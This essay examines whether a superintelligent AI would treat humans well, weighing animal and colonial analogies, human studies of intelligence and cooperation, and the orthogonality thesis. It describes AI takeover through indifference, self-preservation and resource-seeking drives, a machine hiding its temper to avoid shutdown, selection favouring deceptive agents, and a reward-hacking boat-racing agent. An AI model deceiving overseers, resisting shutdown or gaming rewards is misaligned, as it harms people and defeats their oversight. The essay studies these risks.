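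But the same laws let people kill most of these animals for food, and factory farming grew enormously while the laws were becoming stricter. Intelligence also can't explain the change in attitudes, because the Europeans who tolerate wolves today are hardly more intelligent than the ones who shot them in 1900. Today's Europeans are richer, fewer of them keep sheep, and they have different values. An AI could have such values too, but only if someone gave it those values or it could reach them by reasoning.

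People ignore many species altogether. In the study by Darimont and colleagues, 69% of the vertebrates had no recorded human use. A superintelligence might take as little interest in people as people take in most frogs. That indifference doesn't protect the frogs, because they still need somewhere to live. Habitat destruction and climate change can harm a species more than hunting does, even if nobody has noticed the species. How safe it is to be ignored depends on how much of the world the stronger party changes.

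### When unequal societies meet

Some people find comparisons with animals unconvincing, because humans can talk, make agreements and appeal to the other side's conscience. Encounters between human societies are a better test of how much those abilities help. A paper led by the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio says that large imbalances of power between human groups "have generally turned out badly for the underdog" (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, 2025). That is right as a general pattern, but outcomes have varied a lot, even within one empire.

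The British settled Tasmania in 1803, when several thousand Aboriginal people lived there by hunting and gathering. The colonists wanted the open grassland for sheep, but it was also some of the best hunting ground. They signed no treaty and did not recognise that the Aboriginal people owned any land. In the Black War of the 1820s and early 1830s, Aboriginal fighters killed about 200 colonists, and colonists killed at least several hundred Aboriginal people. Disease and the abduction of women did further damage. The government moved about 200 survivors to Flinders Island, where most of them died before the remaining 47 returned in 1847. Within about 40 years, colonisation had destroyed the society that the British found, though thousands of descendants of Aboriginal Tasmanians live in Tasmania today.

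Māori and settlers in New Zealand reached an accommodation that has lasted, though it was unjust in many ways. In 1840 there were perhaps 80,000 Māori and only about 2,000 settlers. The Māori farmed and fished, sold food and flax to the settlers, and had bought thousands of muskets. That year more than 500 chiefs signed the Treaty of Waitangi with the British Crown, which promised that they would keep their lands for as long as they wished. The Crown broke many of its promises. As settlers came to outnumber the Māori, war broke out over land and the government confiscated large areas. By 1896 the Māori population had fallen to about 42,000, mainly because of disease. But Māori have had their own seats in parliament since 1867, and since 1975 a tribunal has examined breaches of the treaty. In the 2023 census, nearly 900,000 people identified as Māori.

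The colonists in both places came from the same country in the same half-century, so their intelligence and values cannot have differed much, but the people they met were in different positions. Māori were numerous and well armed, which made war against them expensive. The early settlers depended on them for food, whereas Tasmania's sheep farmers gained little from having Aboriginal neighbours. The treaty also recognised Māori ownership while the settlers were still few, and later generations of Māori could appeal to it after the balance of power had turned against them.

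The Māori case gives some support to the hope of settling terms with AI while humans are still the stronger side. But Māori could adopt muskets, grow wheat for the Sydney market and argue cases in court because they were just as intelligent as the British. People who fell behind a superintelligence might have no way to catch up. Even in New Zealand, the terms got worse once the settlers no longer needed Māori goodwill.

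### Bees, squirrels and dogs

Some optimists hope that an AI would look after people as people look after bees. They are relying on mutualism, a relationship that benefits both species. Wolves and gelada monkeys in the Ethiopian highlands are another example. The wolves walk among the grazing monkeys and usually leave the young alone, though the young would be easy prey, probably because the wolves find more rodents near the monkeys. The monkeys may in turn get some protection from other predators.

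Both examples depend on the stronger species needing the weaker one. People protect honeybees because nothing else pollinates so many crops so cheaply, and a wolf that attacked young geladas would lose an easy way to find rodents. Adult geladas can also fight back, so the gap in power between them and the wolves is small. Horses show what can happen when the need ends. The United States had more than 20 million horses and mules around 1915 but only about 3 million by 1960, after tractors and cars had taken over their work. Farmers had stopped breeding them, though not out of hostility. A superintelligence that could build machines to do everything people do would need people even less than a modern farmer needs a horse.

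Bengio and colleagues think that an invasive species is a better comparison than a predator. A predator can't eat all of its prey without losing its food supply, and the two live in different ways. Developers design AI to do what people do, so it would move into the place that humans now occupy. The grey squirrels that people brought to Britain from North America in the nineteenth century are a good example of an invasive species. They have replaced red squirrels across most of England and Wales without having to attack them, mainly by getting more food out of the same woods and by carrying a virus that kills the reds.

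But two squirrels compete because they eat the same nuts, whereas an AI could do the same work as people without needing the same things. An AI that replaces an accountant may take away the accountant's salary, but it does not need the food that the salary paid for. Conflict over land, energy and materials is more likely if the AI keeps expanding. Squirrels spread because evolution gave them a drive to survive and breed. Bengio and colleagues do not claim that every AI would have such a drive, but they argue that an AI could acquire one, either because surviving helps with almost any goal or because somebody deliberately builds it in.

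Human Progress considers this difference in origin the main flaw in the gorilla problem, since natural selection shaped both gorillas and the people who now threaten them. The essay compares AI with dogs instead. Companies decide which AI systems to release and try to remove behaviour that customers dislike, just as breeders kept the friendly dogs and got rid of the ones that bit. Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety argues that competition between companies and armies is a kind of natural selection and will favour selfish systems. The essay counters that an animal is domesticated as long as humans control its breeding, and that humans still decide which AI systems to develop.

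That answer holds only while humans stay in charge. By the essay's definition, an animal that escapes human control becomes feral, and an AI that designed its own successors would be in much the same position. Breeders also judge a dog by its behavior, which works because few dogs could hide their temper for years to avoid being put down, but a very intelligent machine might be able to do so. And although dogs are friendly to people, they were bred by a more intelligent species, and no species has ever bred something more intelligent than itself and kept it tame.

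None of these comparisons can settle how a designed mind would behave, because the weaker parties, such as gorillas and red squirrels, had no say in what the stronger ones wanted. AI developers, by contrast, are trying to choose the goals of the systems they build. If they succeed, a superintelligence might protect people even when it had no use for them and could use their land for something else. Otherwise, people would have to hope that it needed them, as farmers need bees, or that it had little use for what they have.

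## Intelligence, cooperation and violence among people

Researchers can test a person's intelligence far more easily than an elephant's. They can also put people in situations where they would gain by being selfish, and record what they do. If intelligence leads to better values, more intelligent people should behave better even when they gain nothing by it. If they behave better only when they benefit, that would support the no-need claim, and peace would last only as long as the benefits did.

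### The prisoner's dilemma

Most of the experiments use a game called the prisoner's dilemma, which takes its name from a story about two suspects whom the police question separately. In the laboratory, two people who cannot talk to each other each choose whether to cooperate or defect, and the experimenter pays them according to both choices. Proto, Rustichini and Sofianos (2019), in *Intelligence, Personality, and Gains from Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, used these payoffs:

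| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| A cooperates | A gets 48, B gets 48 | A gets 12, B gets 50 |
| A defects | A gets 50, B gets 12 | A gets 25, B gets 25 |

If B cooperates, A earns 50 by defecting and 48 by cooperating. If B defects, A earns 25 by defecting and 12 by cooperating. The same is true for B, so each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does. But if both defect, they earn 25 each, instead of the 48 each they would earn by cooperating. The game is a social dilemma, a situation in which each party gains by acting selfishly but all do worse if everyone does.

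The calculation changes if the two players expect to meet again. In the main version of the experiment, each round had a 75% chance of leading to another, so a pair played four rounds on average. Suppose B cooperates until A defects, and then defects for good. A can expect 192 points by always cooperating (four rounds at 48) and 125 by defecting from the start (50 in the first round and 25 in each of three more).

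B might also always defect, in which case A loses 13 points by cooperating in the first round. Cooperating is still the better choice if A thinks there is at least a one-in-six chance that B will cooperate in return. When the chance of another round is only 50%, A needs to be about 38% sure, because there will be fewer rounds in which to make up the loss.

fchaubard argues that the Golden Rule, treating others as you would like them to treat you, is a Nash equilibrium for sufficiently intelligent beings. In a Nash equilibrium, nobody can gain by being the only one to change strategy. But if B cooperates no matter what A does, A can gain by defecting in every round. Cooperation is stable only if players stop cooperating with those who cheat them. Two players who always defect are also in a Nash equilibrium, since neither would gain by being the only one to cooperate. Intelligent players could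 therefore end up in either situation.

### When more intelligent players cooperate more

*Are smarter groups more cooperative?* (Jones, 2008) pooled 36 repeated prisoner's dilemma experiments run at universities between 1959 and 2003. Students cooperated 5–8% more often for every extra 100 points in their university's average score on the SAT, the American university entrance test. The study compared universities, so it could not show whether the more intelligent students at each one cooperated more. Universities with high scores also tend to have richer students, who may find it easier to trust strangers.

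Proto's team ran experiments at the University of Warwick with 792 people, nearly all of whom had never studied game theory. In the main version, players first took Raven's test, which asks people to complete visual patterns. The researchers then put high scorers in some sessions and low scorers in others, without telling them how they had been divided. Two days after the test, the players returned to play for money, with a new partner for each repeated game.

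High and low scorers cooperated about equally often in the first few games. Later, cooperation rose to between 80% and 90% in the high-scoring sessions but stayed at about 40% in the low-scoring ones. Kindness doesn't seem to explain the difference. When the researchers asked afterwards, about the same share of each group said they had cooperated because it was right or because it felt nice.

High scorers were better at sticking to a profitable plan. Low scorers more often defected right after both players had cooperated, which gained them 2 points but risked losing many more. Proto and colleagues compare this to "goal neglect", in which people can state a rule but fail to follow it. High scorers were at least as likely as low scorers to punish a partner who defected.

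When the researchers cut the chance of another round to 50%, both groups cooperated little, except in one high-scoring session where cooperation rose. They also tried the stag hunt, a game in which a player gains nothing by abandoning a partner who cooperates. Both groups soon learned to cooperate and kept doing so. Intelligence made a difference when cooperation brought large gains in the long run but defecting was tempting in the short run.

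The results of games played only once are mixed. Kanazawa and Fontaine (2013) found that more intelligent players defected more often in a single prisoner's dilemma. *Individual Characteristics vs. Experience* describes a study by Yamagishi and colleagues in which players who consistently made selfish choices tended to have higher IQs. Psychological tests suggested that these players might be selfish only when they expected no future consequences. But in a 2009 study by Burks and colleagues, more intelligent people sent more money to a partner before knowing whether the partner would return any. When they moved second, they gave more to generous partners and less to stingy ones.

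Whether intelligent players cooperate also depends on their partners. Al-Ubaydli, Jones and Weel found that a pair's average IQ score helped predict whether both would cooperate. In the Warwick sessions that mixed high and low scorers, cooperation rose in both groups and their earnings converged, so the high scorers do not seem to have exploited the others. But the players in those sessions did not know one another's scores. *Intelligence Disclosure and Cooperation in Repeated Interactions*, by Lambrecht, Proto and colleagues, found that people cooperated less when they did know, because higher scorers trusted lower-scoring partners less. In one version of another game, where the players prefer different outcomes, higher scorers tried to force the one they wanted.

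### Generosity outside the laboratory

Experiments on giving money away have also produced conflicting results, and students may behave differently in a laboratory than they would with their own savings. Elinder and Erixson (2025), in *An inquiry into the relationship between intelligence and prosocial behavior*, used Swedish government records instead. Sweden used to test nearly every young man's cognitive ability when he enlisted for military service. The two economists compared the scores of 1.2 million people, almost all men, with how those people behaved decades later.

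Uppsala University's *Intelligence Linked to Behaviors That Benefit Society* (2025) reports that men who scored one standard deviation higher, or about 15 IQ points, were 40% more likely to give to charity, 31% more likely to vote and 14% more likely to own an environmentally friendly car. Some of this reflects upbringing. When Elinder and Erixson compared 5,890 pairs of twins in a 2023 version of the paper, the figures fell to 26%, 11% and 13%. Income, education and family situation explained little of the remaining link. Genes could still explain part of it, because the pairs included non-identical twins, who are no more closely related than other siblings.

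This is good evidence that more intelligent people do somewhat more for strangers, at least in Sweden. But a man counted as a donor if he gave 200 kronor, about $20, over four years, and people who give to charity can still support a war.

*Intelligence-Personality Relations* (Stanek and Ones, 2023) is the closest thing to a meta-analysis of intelligence and kindness, though it covers personality traits rather than acts of giving. It reports a correlation of 0.26 between cognitive ability and compassion, after correcting for measurement error. For cooperation and for lack of aggression, the correlation was zero. The compassion estimate covers almost 360,000 people but only 17 samples, so a few very large samples probably dominate it. Stanek and Ones also warn that some of their results weaken when they leave out their largest sample.

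Other recent work is less favourable to Thompson's view that smarter people tend to be kinder. Michael Zakharin and Timothy Bates of the University of Edinburgh studied 1,320 adults, according to GOOD. They found that people with higher cognitive ability endorse moral values less strongly across the board, as Dolan reported in *People with higher cognitive ability have weaker moral foundations, new study finds* (2025). These people may simply be more reluctant to give strong answers on a questionnaire, and people who endorse a value less strongly do not necessarily behave worse. *What Childhood Leaves Behind* (2026), a study of childhood disadvantage with a sample of 24,140 people in the UK, also disputes that cognitive ability uniformly predicts prosocial traits.

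### Violent crime

Crime bears more directly on peacefulness than charity does. Frisell, Pawitan and Långström (2012), in *Is the Association between General Cognitive Ability and Violent Crime*, compared the cognitive test scores of 700,514 men born in Sweden between 1961 and 1975, taken at enlistment, with court records up to 2009. They counted offences from threats to homicide but left out sexual crimes.

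The test used a nine-point scale with an average of 5. Brothers in the study without a violent conviction averaged 5.2, and those with one averaged 3.8. Conviction rates fell steadily as scores rose. By a rough calculation from the team's model, about 11% of men who scored 3 would have a violent conviction, compared with about 2.5% of men who scored 7.

The link hardly changed when the researchers adjusted for family income, having a single mother and the size of the home town. This suggests that poverty isn't the main explanation, even though poor children tend to get lower scores and are more likely to commit crimes later. But these are crude measures of a childhood, so the researchers also compared brothers who grew up together. Among brothers, the link was about half as strong, which would narrow the gap in the example to roughly 8% against 4%. Some of that drop comes from errors in the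 test scores, which distort comparisons between similar people more. The rest probably comes from things brothers share, such as the way their parents raised them.

Education is harder to control for because intelligence can affect it. If boys who find lessons difficult drop out and then get into fights, controlling for schooling would hide part of the effect of intelligence. Comparing brothers also cannot separate the effect of intelligence from that of impulsiveness, which is about as heritable as intelligence.

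The study could count only crimes that ended in a conviction. Frisell and colleagues think less intelligent offenders are easier to identify and may do worse under questioning, so court records probably exaggerate the link between low intelligence and violent crime. Detection is unlikely to explain the whole link, because earlier research also found one when people reported their own offences. More intelligent men probably commit less violent crime, though the difference is smaller than the difference in conviction rates.

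### Has better reasoning made societies less violent?

Crime figures leave out most organised violence, since a soldier who kills under orders usually commits no crime. fchaubard expects that humanity has become less barbaric over its history. The psychologist Steven Pinker made the best-known case for this view in *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011). Homicide rates in western Europe have fallen more than tenfold since the Middle Ages, governments have abolished slavery and judicial torture, and the great powers have not fought one another directly since the Korean War.

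Pinker gives several reasons for the decline in violence, including stronger governments, more trade and what he calls the escalator of reason. Average IQ scores rose by about three points a decade during the twentieth century, with some of the largest gains in abstract reasoning. Pinker argues that abstract reasoning helps people look beyond their own point of view. This makes it harder for them to claim that their own side's interests matter more just because it is their side, and may lead them to see war as a problem to solve instead of a contest to win.

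This may explain some reforms, but it does not fit the timing of changes in homicide well. Most of the fall in Europe's homicide rate came before IQ tests existed and before most children went to school. In the United States, the murder rate doubled between the early 1960s and 1980 while test scores kept rising. Pinker himself attributes the long fall in homicide mainly to governments and commerce.

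The decline of war is more doubtful. Most wars kill thousands of people, but the Second World War killed more than 50 million, and a few wars on that scale account for most war deaths. Because such wars are rare, several decades without one could be luck.

Aaron Clauset, a computer scientist, tested this in *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), using 95 wars between countries from 1823 to 2003. Of the deadliest quarter, 19 began before 1940 and only five in the 64 years from 1940. But if such wars started at random and at a constant rate, one would expect eight or nine in 64 years, and chance would produce five or fewer about one time in seven. Using a more elaborate model, Clauset estimated that the relative peace since 1945 would have to last another 100 to 140 years to become statistically significant.

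Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb examined about two thousand years of conflicts in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts* (2016). They scaled each death toll to today's world population. Wars with at least ten million deaths on this scale were more than a century apart on average, so 70 years without one is not unusual. They also argue that the average death toll of past wars understates the danger, because the record probably doesn't include the worst war that could happen. Ancient death tolls are often little more than guesses, but they found that their conclusions held even if many of the figures were badly wrong.

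In *Only the Dead* (2019), the political scientist Bear Braumoeller looked at how often countries use force against those they are in a position to fight. He found no long decline over the nineteenth and twentieth centuries, only a drop after the Cold War ended. He also found no sign that wars had become less likely to escalate. More recently, the Uppsala Conflict Data Program counted 61 conflicts involving a state in 2024, the most in any year since 1946.

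The three replies show that the data do not establish a lasting decline in war, but not that the risk of war has stayed the same. If the risk had halved in 1945, a few decades of data could easily fail to show it. Pinker has answered that he never predicted the peace would last. The critics' statistics also do not address his evidence on homicide. Even if war has declined, fear of nuclear weapons may explain the decline better than improved reasoning does.

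### How intelligence makes people better at killing

Nuclear weapons took great intelligence to build. Some of the best physicists of the twentieth century worked on the first ones, many because they feared that Hitler would get one first. Chimpanzees who kill their neighbours need about eight attackers for each victim, whereas the bomb that a single American aircraft dropped on Hiroshima had killed somewhere between 70,000 and 140,000 people by the end of 1945.

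People can use the same ability to save lives and to kill. The German chemist Fritz Haber found a way to make ammonia from nitrogen in the air, and fertiliser made this way now helps feed billions of people. In April 1915, he also supervised the first large chlorine gas attack, at Ypres in Belgium.

Mass killing also requires planning. In January 1942, fifteen senior officials met at Wannsee in Berlin to coordinate the murder of Europe's Jews, and about half of them had doctorates. After the war, the American psychologist Gustave Gilbert gave an IQ test to 21 leading Nazis on trial at Nuremberg. Their average score was 128, and only one scored below 110. Senior officials in most governments would probably also score well, so the results don't suggest that intelligence makes people murderous. But high intelligence did not stop these men, and it probably helped them run a large state at war.

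These crimes also depended on cooperation. An army whose soldiers trust one another is more dangerous to its enemies. The prisoner's dilemma misses this effect because two players who cooperate in it hurt nobody else. If intelligence helps people work together for a distant reward, it can make a group more peaceful internally and more deadly to outsiders. A more intelligent society might therefore have fewer murders but still be capable of a much worse war.

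### What carries over to machines

A commenter on the forum post *[LINK] Higher intelligence correlates with greater cooperation* notes that Jones's study covers only humans. The commenter sees no implications for AI or intelligent aliens, "which don't have our motivations". That goes slightly too far, since patience is an advantage in a repeated game even for players who aren't human. A superintelligence would probably be very good at keeping to a profitable agreement and would be unlikely to break one for 2 points. Researchers can also have AI models play the same games to see how they behave.

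But the human results may depend on emotions that a machine might not share. Most people, whatever their IQ, feel some guilt when they hurt someone. Frisell and colleagues mention clinical studies suggesting that, among people with psychopathic personalities, higher intelligence may be associated with more violence. The evidence is thin, but it fits the idea that intelligence mainly helps people act on the motives they already have. If so, we could infer little about a mind with different motives from the links between intelligence and charity or crime in humans.

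People are also fairly equal in strength. The philosopher Thomas Hobbes observed in 1651 that even the weakest person can kill the strongest, by plotting in secret or joining with others. Even the cleverest criminal has to sleep and can be imprisoned. At Warwick, the high scorers could not take their partners' points by force, and any partner they cheated could make them lose 23 points a round by refusing to cooperate again. Humans might have no comparable way to punish a superintelligence, and repeated games work differently when players are so unequal.

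The experiment by Lambrecht and colleagues may be closer to that situation because its players knew who was more intelligent, though they were still people with similar powers. The more intelligent players trusted their partners less. A superintelligence would also know that humans were less able than it was, and it might have good reason to doubt that they could keep a complicated agreement.

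## Whether greater intelligence would bring better goals

The studies of people suggest that intelligence mostly helps us act on motives we already have. A superintelligence could be different if it worked out what is right and came to want it because it is right. Thompson and Gawdat both expect something like this. The idea is at least as old as Socrates, who argued that nobody does wrong knowingly.

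### From moral truth to good behaviour

The argument needs three premises:

1. Some moral claims are true, whatever anyone thinks or wants.
2. A superintelligence would discover these truths.
3. Knowing them would move it to act on them.

If all three hold, a superintelligence would do the right thing even if its makers had built it to do something else. *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (Häggström, 2021) calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and notes that philosophers dispute every part of it.

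Philosophers who accept that there are moral truths of this kind are called moral realists. J. L. Mackie rejected realism because he thought moral claims are about facts that don't exist. Simon Blackburn thinks they express attitudes, although he is as certain as any realist that it is wrong to stamp on babies. However, *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* (Dung, 2024) cites a 2020 survey in which 65% of specialists in the foundations of ethics accepted or leaned towards realism, while 26% took the opposite side.

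Moral sceptics doubt that anyone can know moral truths, even if they exist. Sharon Street has argued that evolution shaped our moral beliefs to help our ancestors survive and have children, so it would be a remarkable coincidence if those beliefs also matched moral truths that don't depend on us. A machine that learned ethics from human writing would start with the same beliefs. But few philosophers are complete sceptics. If people can find moral truths, a machine that reasons better than they do about everything else should find more of them.

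Bostrom wrote in 2003 that, to the extent that ethics is a matter of thinking, a superintelligence could easily surpass humans in the quality of its moral thinking. He added that its designers would have to specify its original motivations. On this view, a machine could know more about right and wrong than any human and still not be motivated to act on that knowledge.

To rule that out, one has to claim that moral knowledge motivates whoever has it, which is a strong form of internalism. Kant thought that greater rationality brings both better moral insight and a stronger motive to follow it. Hume disagreed, and Philippa Foot argued in 1972 that someone who sees what morality requires and doesn't care may be a villain without being irrational. In the 2020 survey, 41% of the specialists leaned towards internalism and 45% against it. If opinions on realism and internalism were unrelated, about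 27% would accept both. The true share is probably smaller because, as Dung points out, realists are more likely than others to reject internalism.

Internalism is also the weakest premise when the mind could be of any kind. Nearly everyone who understands morality cares about it at least a little, but this may be because people also feel sympathy and guilt, and grow up among others who reward them for being kind. A machine might understand morality without having those feelings or that upbringing, and so might not care about it.

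Dung imagines a professor who writes excellent papers on ethics and gives sound moral advice but has no inclination to follow it. Strong internalists accept that such a person could exist, but say that when she calls killing wrong, she isn't sincerely judging it to be wrong, perhaps because she doesn't fully grasp the word. They could say the same of a superintelligence that called killing wrong and then turned everyone into paperclips. Even if they were right about the word, that wouldn't prevent the deaths. Many internalists hold a weaker view, which gives even less protection, that moral judgements motivate only people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and that other desires can outweigh them.

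Alan Gewirth tried another way to get from reason to morality. He argued that any agent must claim a right to its own freedom and well-being, since it can't pursue anything without them. Other agents have the same grounds for claiming those rights, so an agent that denied them those rights would contradict itself. Myers and Everett, in *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, mention a proposal that AI systems would converge on morality for this reason. The step from needing something to having a right to it is doubtful. A machine that makes paperclips can know that it needs electricity without believing that it has a right to any, so it would not contradict itself by taking ours.

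Some people find history more persuasive. According to Dung, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson has pointed out that very few of the great scientists of the twentieth century supported Nazi Germany. Philipp Lenard and Johannes Stark, both Nobel laureates in physics, were exceptions. But many of the others were Jewish or had Jewish colleagues whom the Nazis drove out, and all of them had ordinary human feelings, so they had reasons to oppose the Nazis that had nothing to do with intelligence.

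Even a superintelligence that found the moral truth and acted on it might not favour humans. The blog post *The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* gives pleasure as an example of something a very intelligent mind would see is worth pursuing. But if pleasure is all that matters, as some utilitarians believe, human brains are a poor way to produce it. Häggström recounts that Bostrom has considered the possibility that such an AI would have strong moral reasons to turn all the matter it could reach, including us, into whatever arrangement yields the most pleasure per kilogram.

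### The orthogonality thesis

The main alternative to the moral argument is the orthogonality thesis, which Bostrom (2012) put in its standard form in *The Superintelligent Will*. It holds that almost any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any final goal, which is something an agent wants for its own sake. Bostrom pictured intelligence and goals as orthogonal (perpendicular) axes of a graph, with a possible mind at nearly every point. On this view, a superintelligence could want only to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay. Bostrom allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold a complicated goal, and an intelligent machine that urgently wanted to be stupid might not remain intelligent for long.

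David Hume argued in 1739 that beliefs alone never move anyone to act. Someone who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella only if she wants to stay dry. Hume wrote that preferring the destruction of the whole world to a scratch on one's finger is not contrary to reason. If he was correct, discoveries about right and wrong could not motivate a machine unless it already wanted to do right.

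The thesis could survive even if Hume was wrong and some moral beliefs do motivate action, because a strong enough desire for something else could override them. A machine might also be brilliant at planning but lack whatever ability it takes to grasp moral truths fully. Bostrom borrows an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, of a man who doesn't care about pain he will feel on a future Tuesday and would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache on Wednesday. Parfit thought this irrational. Bostrom takes no side, because such a man could still be extremely good at getting what he wants, and that is the kind of intelligence that would make a machine dangerous.

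These arguments support only the weak form of the thesis, that a highly intelligent mind with terrible goals is possible. The strong form is that such minds are likely. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses* rightly complains that people swap one for the other and so exaggerate the chance of hostile AI. At least two people have written a whole novel without the letter e, but that is very little evidence that the next novel we pick up will lack it. Bostrom says in a footnote that the thesis concerns what is logically possible, not how easy it would be to give a machine a particular goal.

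He did claim that it would be easier to build an AI with a simple goal, such as counting sand, than one with human values. This was more convincing in 2012 than it is now. Developers today usually start with a model trained on human writing, which already contains a detailed representation of what people value. Giving such a model the sole goal of counting sand may not be easier than giving it human values.

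Dung offers some evidence for the strong form from reinforcement learning, a method in which a system tries out actions and training strengthens the ones that earn more reward. Developers can choose almost any reward, and the system gets better at collecting it. In 2016, OpenAI described a program it had trained to earn points in a boat-racing game. The program learned to circle endlessly in a lagoon, hitting the same targets, and it outscored human players without finishing the race. Getting better at earning points did not lead it to pursue the race itself. Dung admits that this may not extend to a superintelligence. Perhaps only certain rewards can train a system to handle every kind of real-world task, and those rewards might also limit the goals it ends up with.

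The philosopher Peter Railton suspects there is such a limit. He suggests that learning what is true about the world and learning what matters ethically depend on each other, and he cites the mental deficits of psychopaths as evidence. If he is right, developers could not easily remove an AI's moral sensitivity without damaging the rest of its intelligence. Dung replies that an AI could be excellent at recognising what matters ethically and still not care. This rebuts the claim that a superintelligence must be good, but Railton's suggestion is about what would usually happen, and only evidence from real systems could settle that.

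*The orthogonality thesis is not obviously true* gives the thesis about a 50% chance of being correct. That estimate is generous to the moral argument, because few specialists accept both moral realism and internalism. But even someone who agrees with it shouldn't count on a superintelligence to discover morality by itself, since that would risk everyone's life on roughly even odds.

### Could a machine think better of its goals?

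*Existential risk from AI and orthogonality* (Müller and Cannon, 2021) argues that people who fear superintelligence use "intelligence" in two senses. They mean a mind that can do everything ours can, only better, when they argue that it would escape human control, but they mean only skill at reaching a goal somebody has supplied when they argue that it could have any goal. But human intelligence includes the ability to ask whether a goal is worth having. For example, an adult playing chess with a small child may realise that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

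Müller and Cannon's main example is an imaginary, greatly improved version of AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human players at Go. Pessimists expect such a machine to realise that it can't win if someone switches it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. Müller and Cannon ask why it would never realise that some things matter more than winning at Go. If it can't think broadly enough to see that, they doubt it could think broadly enough to take over the world. They accept that a narrower machine could still do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

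Häggström replies that the machine could consider all these thoughts and reject some of them. Intelligence includes the ability to reject falsehoods, such as the claim that the moon is made of green cheese. If "better" means "leads to more wins at Go", the claim that keeping a promise is better than breaking it is false when both lead to the same number of wins. If "better" means something else, such as less suffering in the world, the machine can agree without changing its goal.

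A superintelligent AI would also have only its current goal as a standard for deciding whether to replace that goal. A machine that wants paperclips would adopt a new goal only if doing so would lead to more paperclips, which it nearly always would not. Häggström describes one exception. A more powerful AI threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the machine adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems, and promises to maintain 10<sup>17</sup> paperclips if it does. The machine agrees only because this would result in more paperclips.

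This is a good answer for a machine with one fixed goal, though Häggström admits that it is partly circular, because it assumes that an intelligent machine can have such a goal. People don't seem to have one. They let their values drift, perhaps because, as Bostrom suggests, they don't know exactly what their final goals are. A machine that learned from people might have a similarly loose collection of aims, and reflection could then change them a good deal, though not necessarily for the better. Häggström credits the researcher Stuart Armstrong with the idea that such a mind may be able to settle on only a limited number of goals. If so, developers would have to make sure that it started close enough to a good one.

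### Do machines lack the drives that make us violent?

Other optimists think a superintelligence would have no reason to be violent, but they don't expect it to discover morality. In a 2015 passage quoted in *Why superintelligence is a threat that should be taken seriously* (Torres, 2017), Pinker wrote that people who fear AI "project a parochial alpha-male psychology" onto intelligence. He asked why they never imagine an AI that develops along female lines, able to solve problems but with no desire to dominate anyone. Yann LeCun, who co-wrote *Don't Fear the Terminator*, reaches a similar conclusion from the fact that AI did not evolve. Both men agree with Bostrom that intelligence doesn't determine what one wants.

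Much human violence comes from anger, jealousy and the pursuit of status, and few developers would want to build those into a computer. But natural selection also gave people sympathy, guilt and love for their children, and a machine with none of our evolved drives would lack these as well.

*The Selfish Machine* (Boudry, 2025) explains why Hendrycks counts competition between AI developers as natural selection. According to the biologist Richard Lewontin, selection requires only that individuals differ, that they pass on their traits, and that some traits help them survive and reproduce. AI systems already meet these conditions, since companies offer different models, build new ones from old ones and drop those that fail. Hendrycks expects companies and governments to adopt the most effective agents they can get, and thinks these will tend to be deceptive and power-seeking.

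Boudry accepts that AI meets Lewontin's conditions, but he points out that dogs do too, and he argues that only blind selection tends to make creatures selfish. He adds that fierce competition can make products safer. Flying has become much safer because passengers avoid airlines that seem careless, and Pan Am went bankrupt partly because of the security failures that the Lockerbie bombing exposed. He also argues that even a hostile government would want weapons that obey it.

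The comparison with airlines is weaker than it looks, because a plane crash is public, it kills the customers, and investigators can usually find the cause before many more planes crash. Customers would have more trouble noticing an AI that deceived them, and might prefer it to an honest one that admitted its failures. Companies will also pay for agents that persist despite obstacles, a trait that is useful in an employee but close to what Hendrycks fears. Selective breeding doesn't prevent side effects, either. Breeders gave pugs flat faces because buyers liked the look, and many pugs now struggle to breathe.

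Boudry changed his mind on one point after reading Hendrycks. He now thinks superintelligent AIs could well evolve a drive to dominate if people ever let them compete in a truly Darwinian environment, though he sees no sign of this happening soon. Simon Friederich, the philosopher who worked with him on the reply, has become less worried about evolution making AI selfish, but he still worries about other ways AI could end in disaster.

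A superintelligence could harm people through indifference, without any drive to dominate them. Torres gives the example of builders who destroy ant colonies to make room for a suburb. Nearly any goal would give a superintelligence some reason to stay in existence and gather resources, a claim Bostrom calls instrumental convergence. A machine's lack of evolved drives is therefore a good reason to expect less cruelty and revenge from it, but not to expect it to leave people what they need.

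### What training on human writing changes

In *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, Fox and Shulman (2010) considered three ways intelligence might make an AI kind. It might find that good behaviour serves its interests, it might acquire lasting good dispositions, or it might come to value human welfare for its own sake. They judged all three insufficient or unlikely unless developers deliberately designed for them. Developers now try to do so by first training a language model to predict enormous amounts of human writing, then training it further to act as a helpful and honest character.

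Optimists think that a model trained on human writing acquires human values along with it. The essay *Attractor Basins, Pattern-Agency, and the Case for ASI Benevolence* accepts that an intelligent mind could in principle have any goal, but argues that this is almost certainly wrong as a prediction about superintelligence descended from language models, because human values would be part of what it is rather than a rule added later. This seems half right. Such a model does learn what people value, but it also learns from the fraudulent letters, war propaganda and instructions for torture that people have written. Human writing equips a model to play almost any human character, so its behavior depends heavily on which one later training selects.

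More capable models tend to agree more with human moral judgements. Myers and Everett attribute this largely to expensive and deliberate work, such as training on people's ratings of the model's answers, and say that a capable model without such work does not show the same agreement. This weakens Thompson's inference from the rising scores on the Defining Issues Test. GPT-4 had a great deal of this training and the original GPT-3 had none, so the training may explain as much of the improvement as intelligence does.

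Thompson's mistake is common. In nine studies with 3,895 participants, Myers and Everett found that people tend to infer that a more intelligent AI is also more moral. In two of the studies, participants rated an AI much like current ones, then read about a breakthrough that rapidly increased its intelligence. Afterward they rated it as more moral, although they had read nothing about its values. They also thought it was more dangerous.

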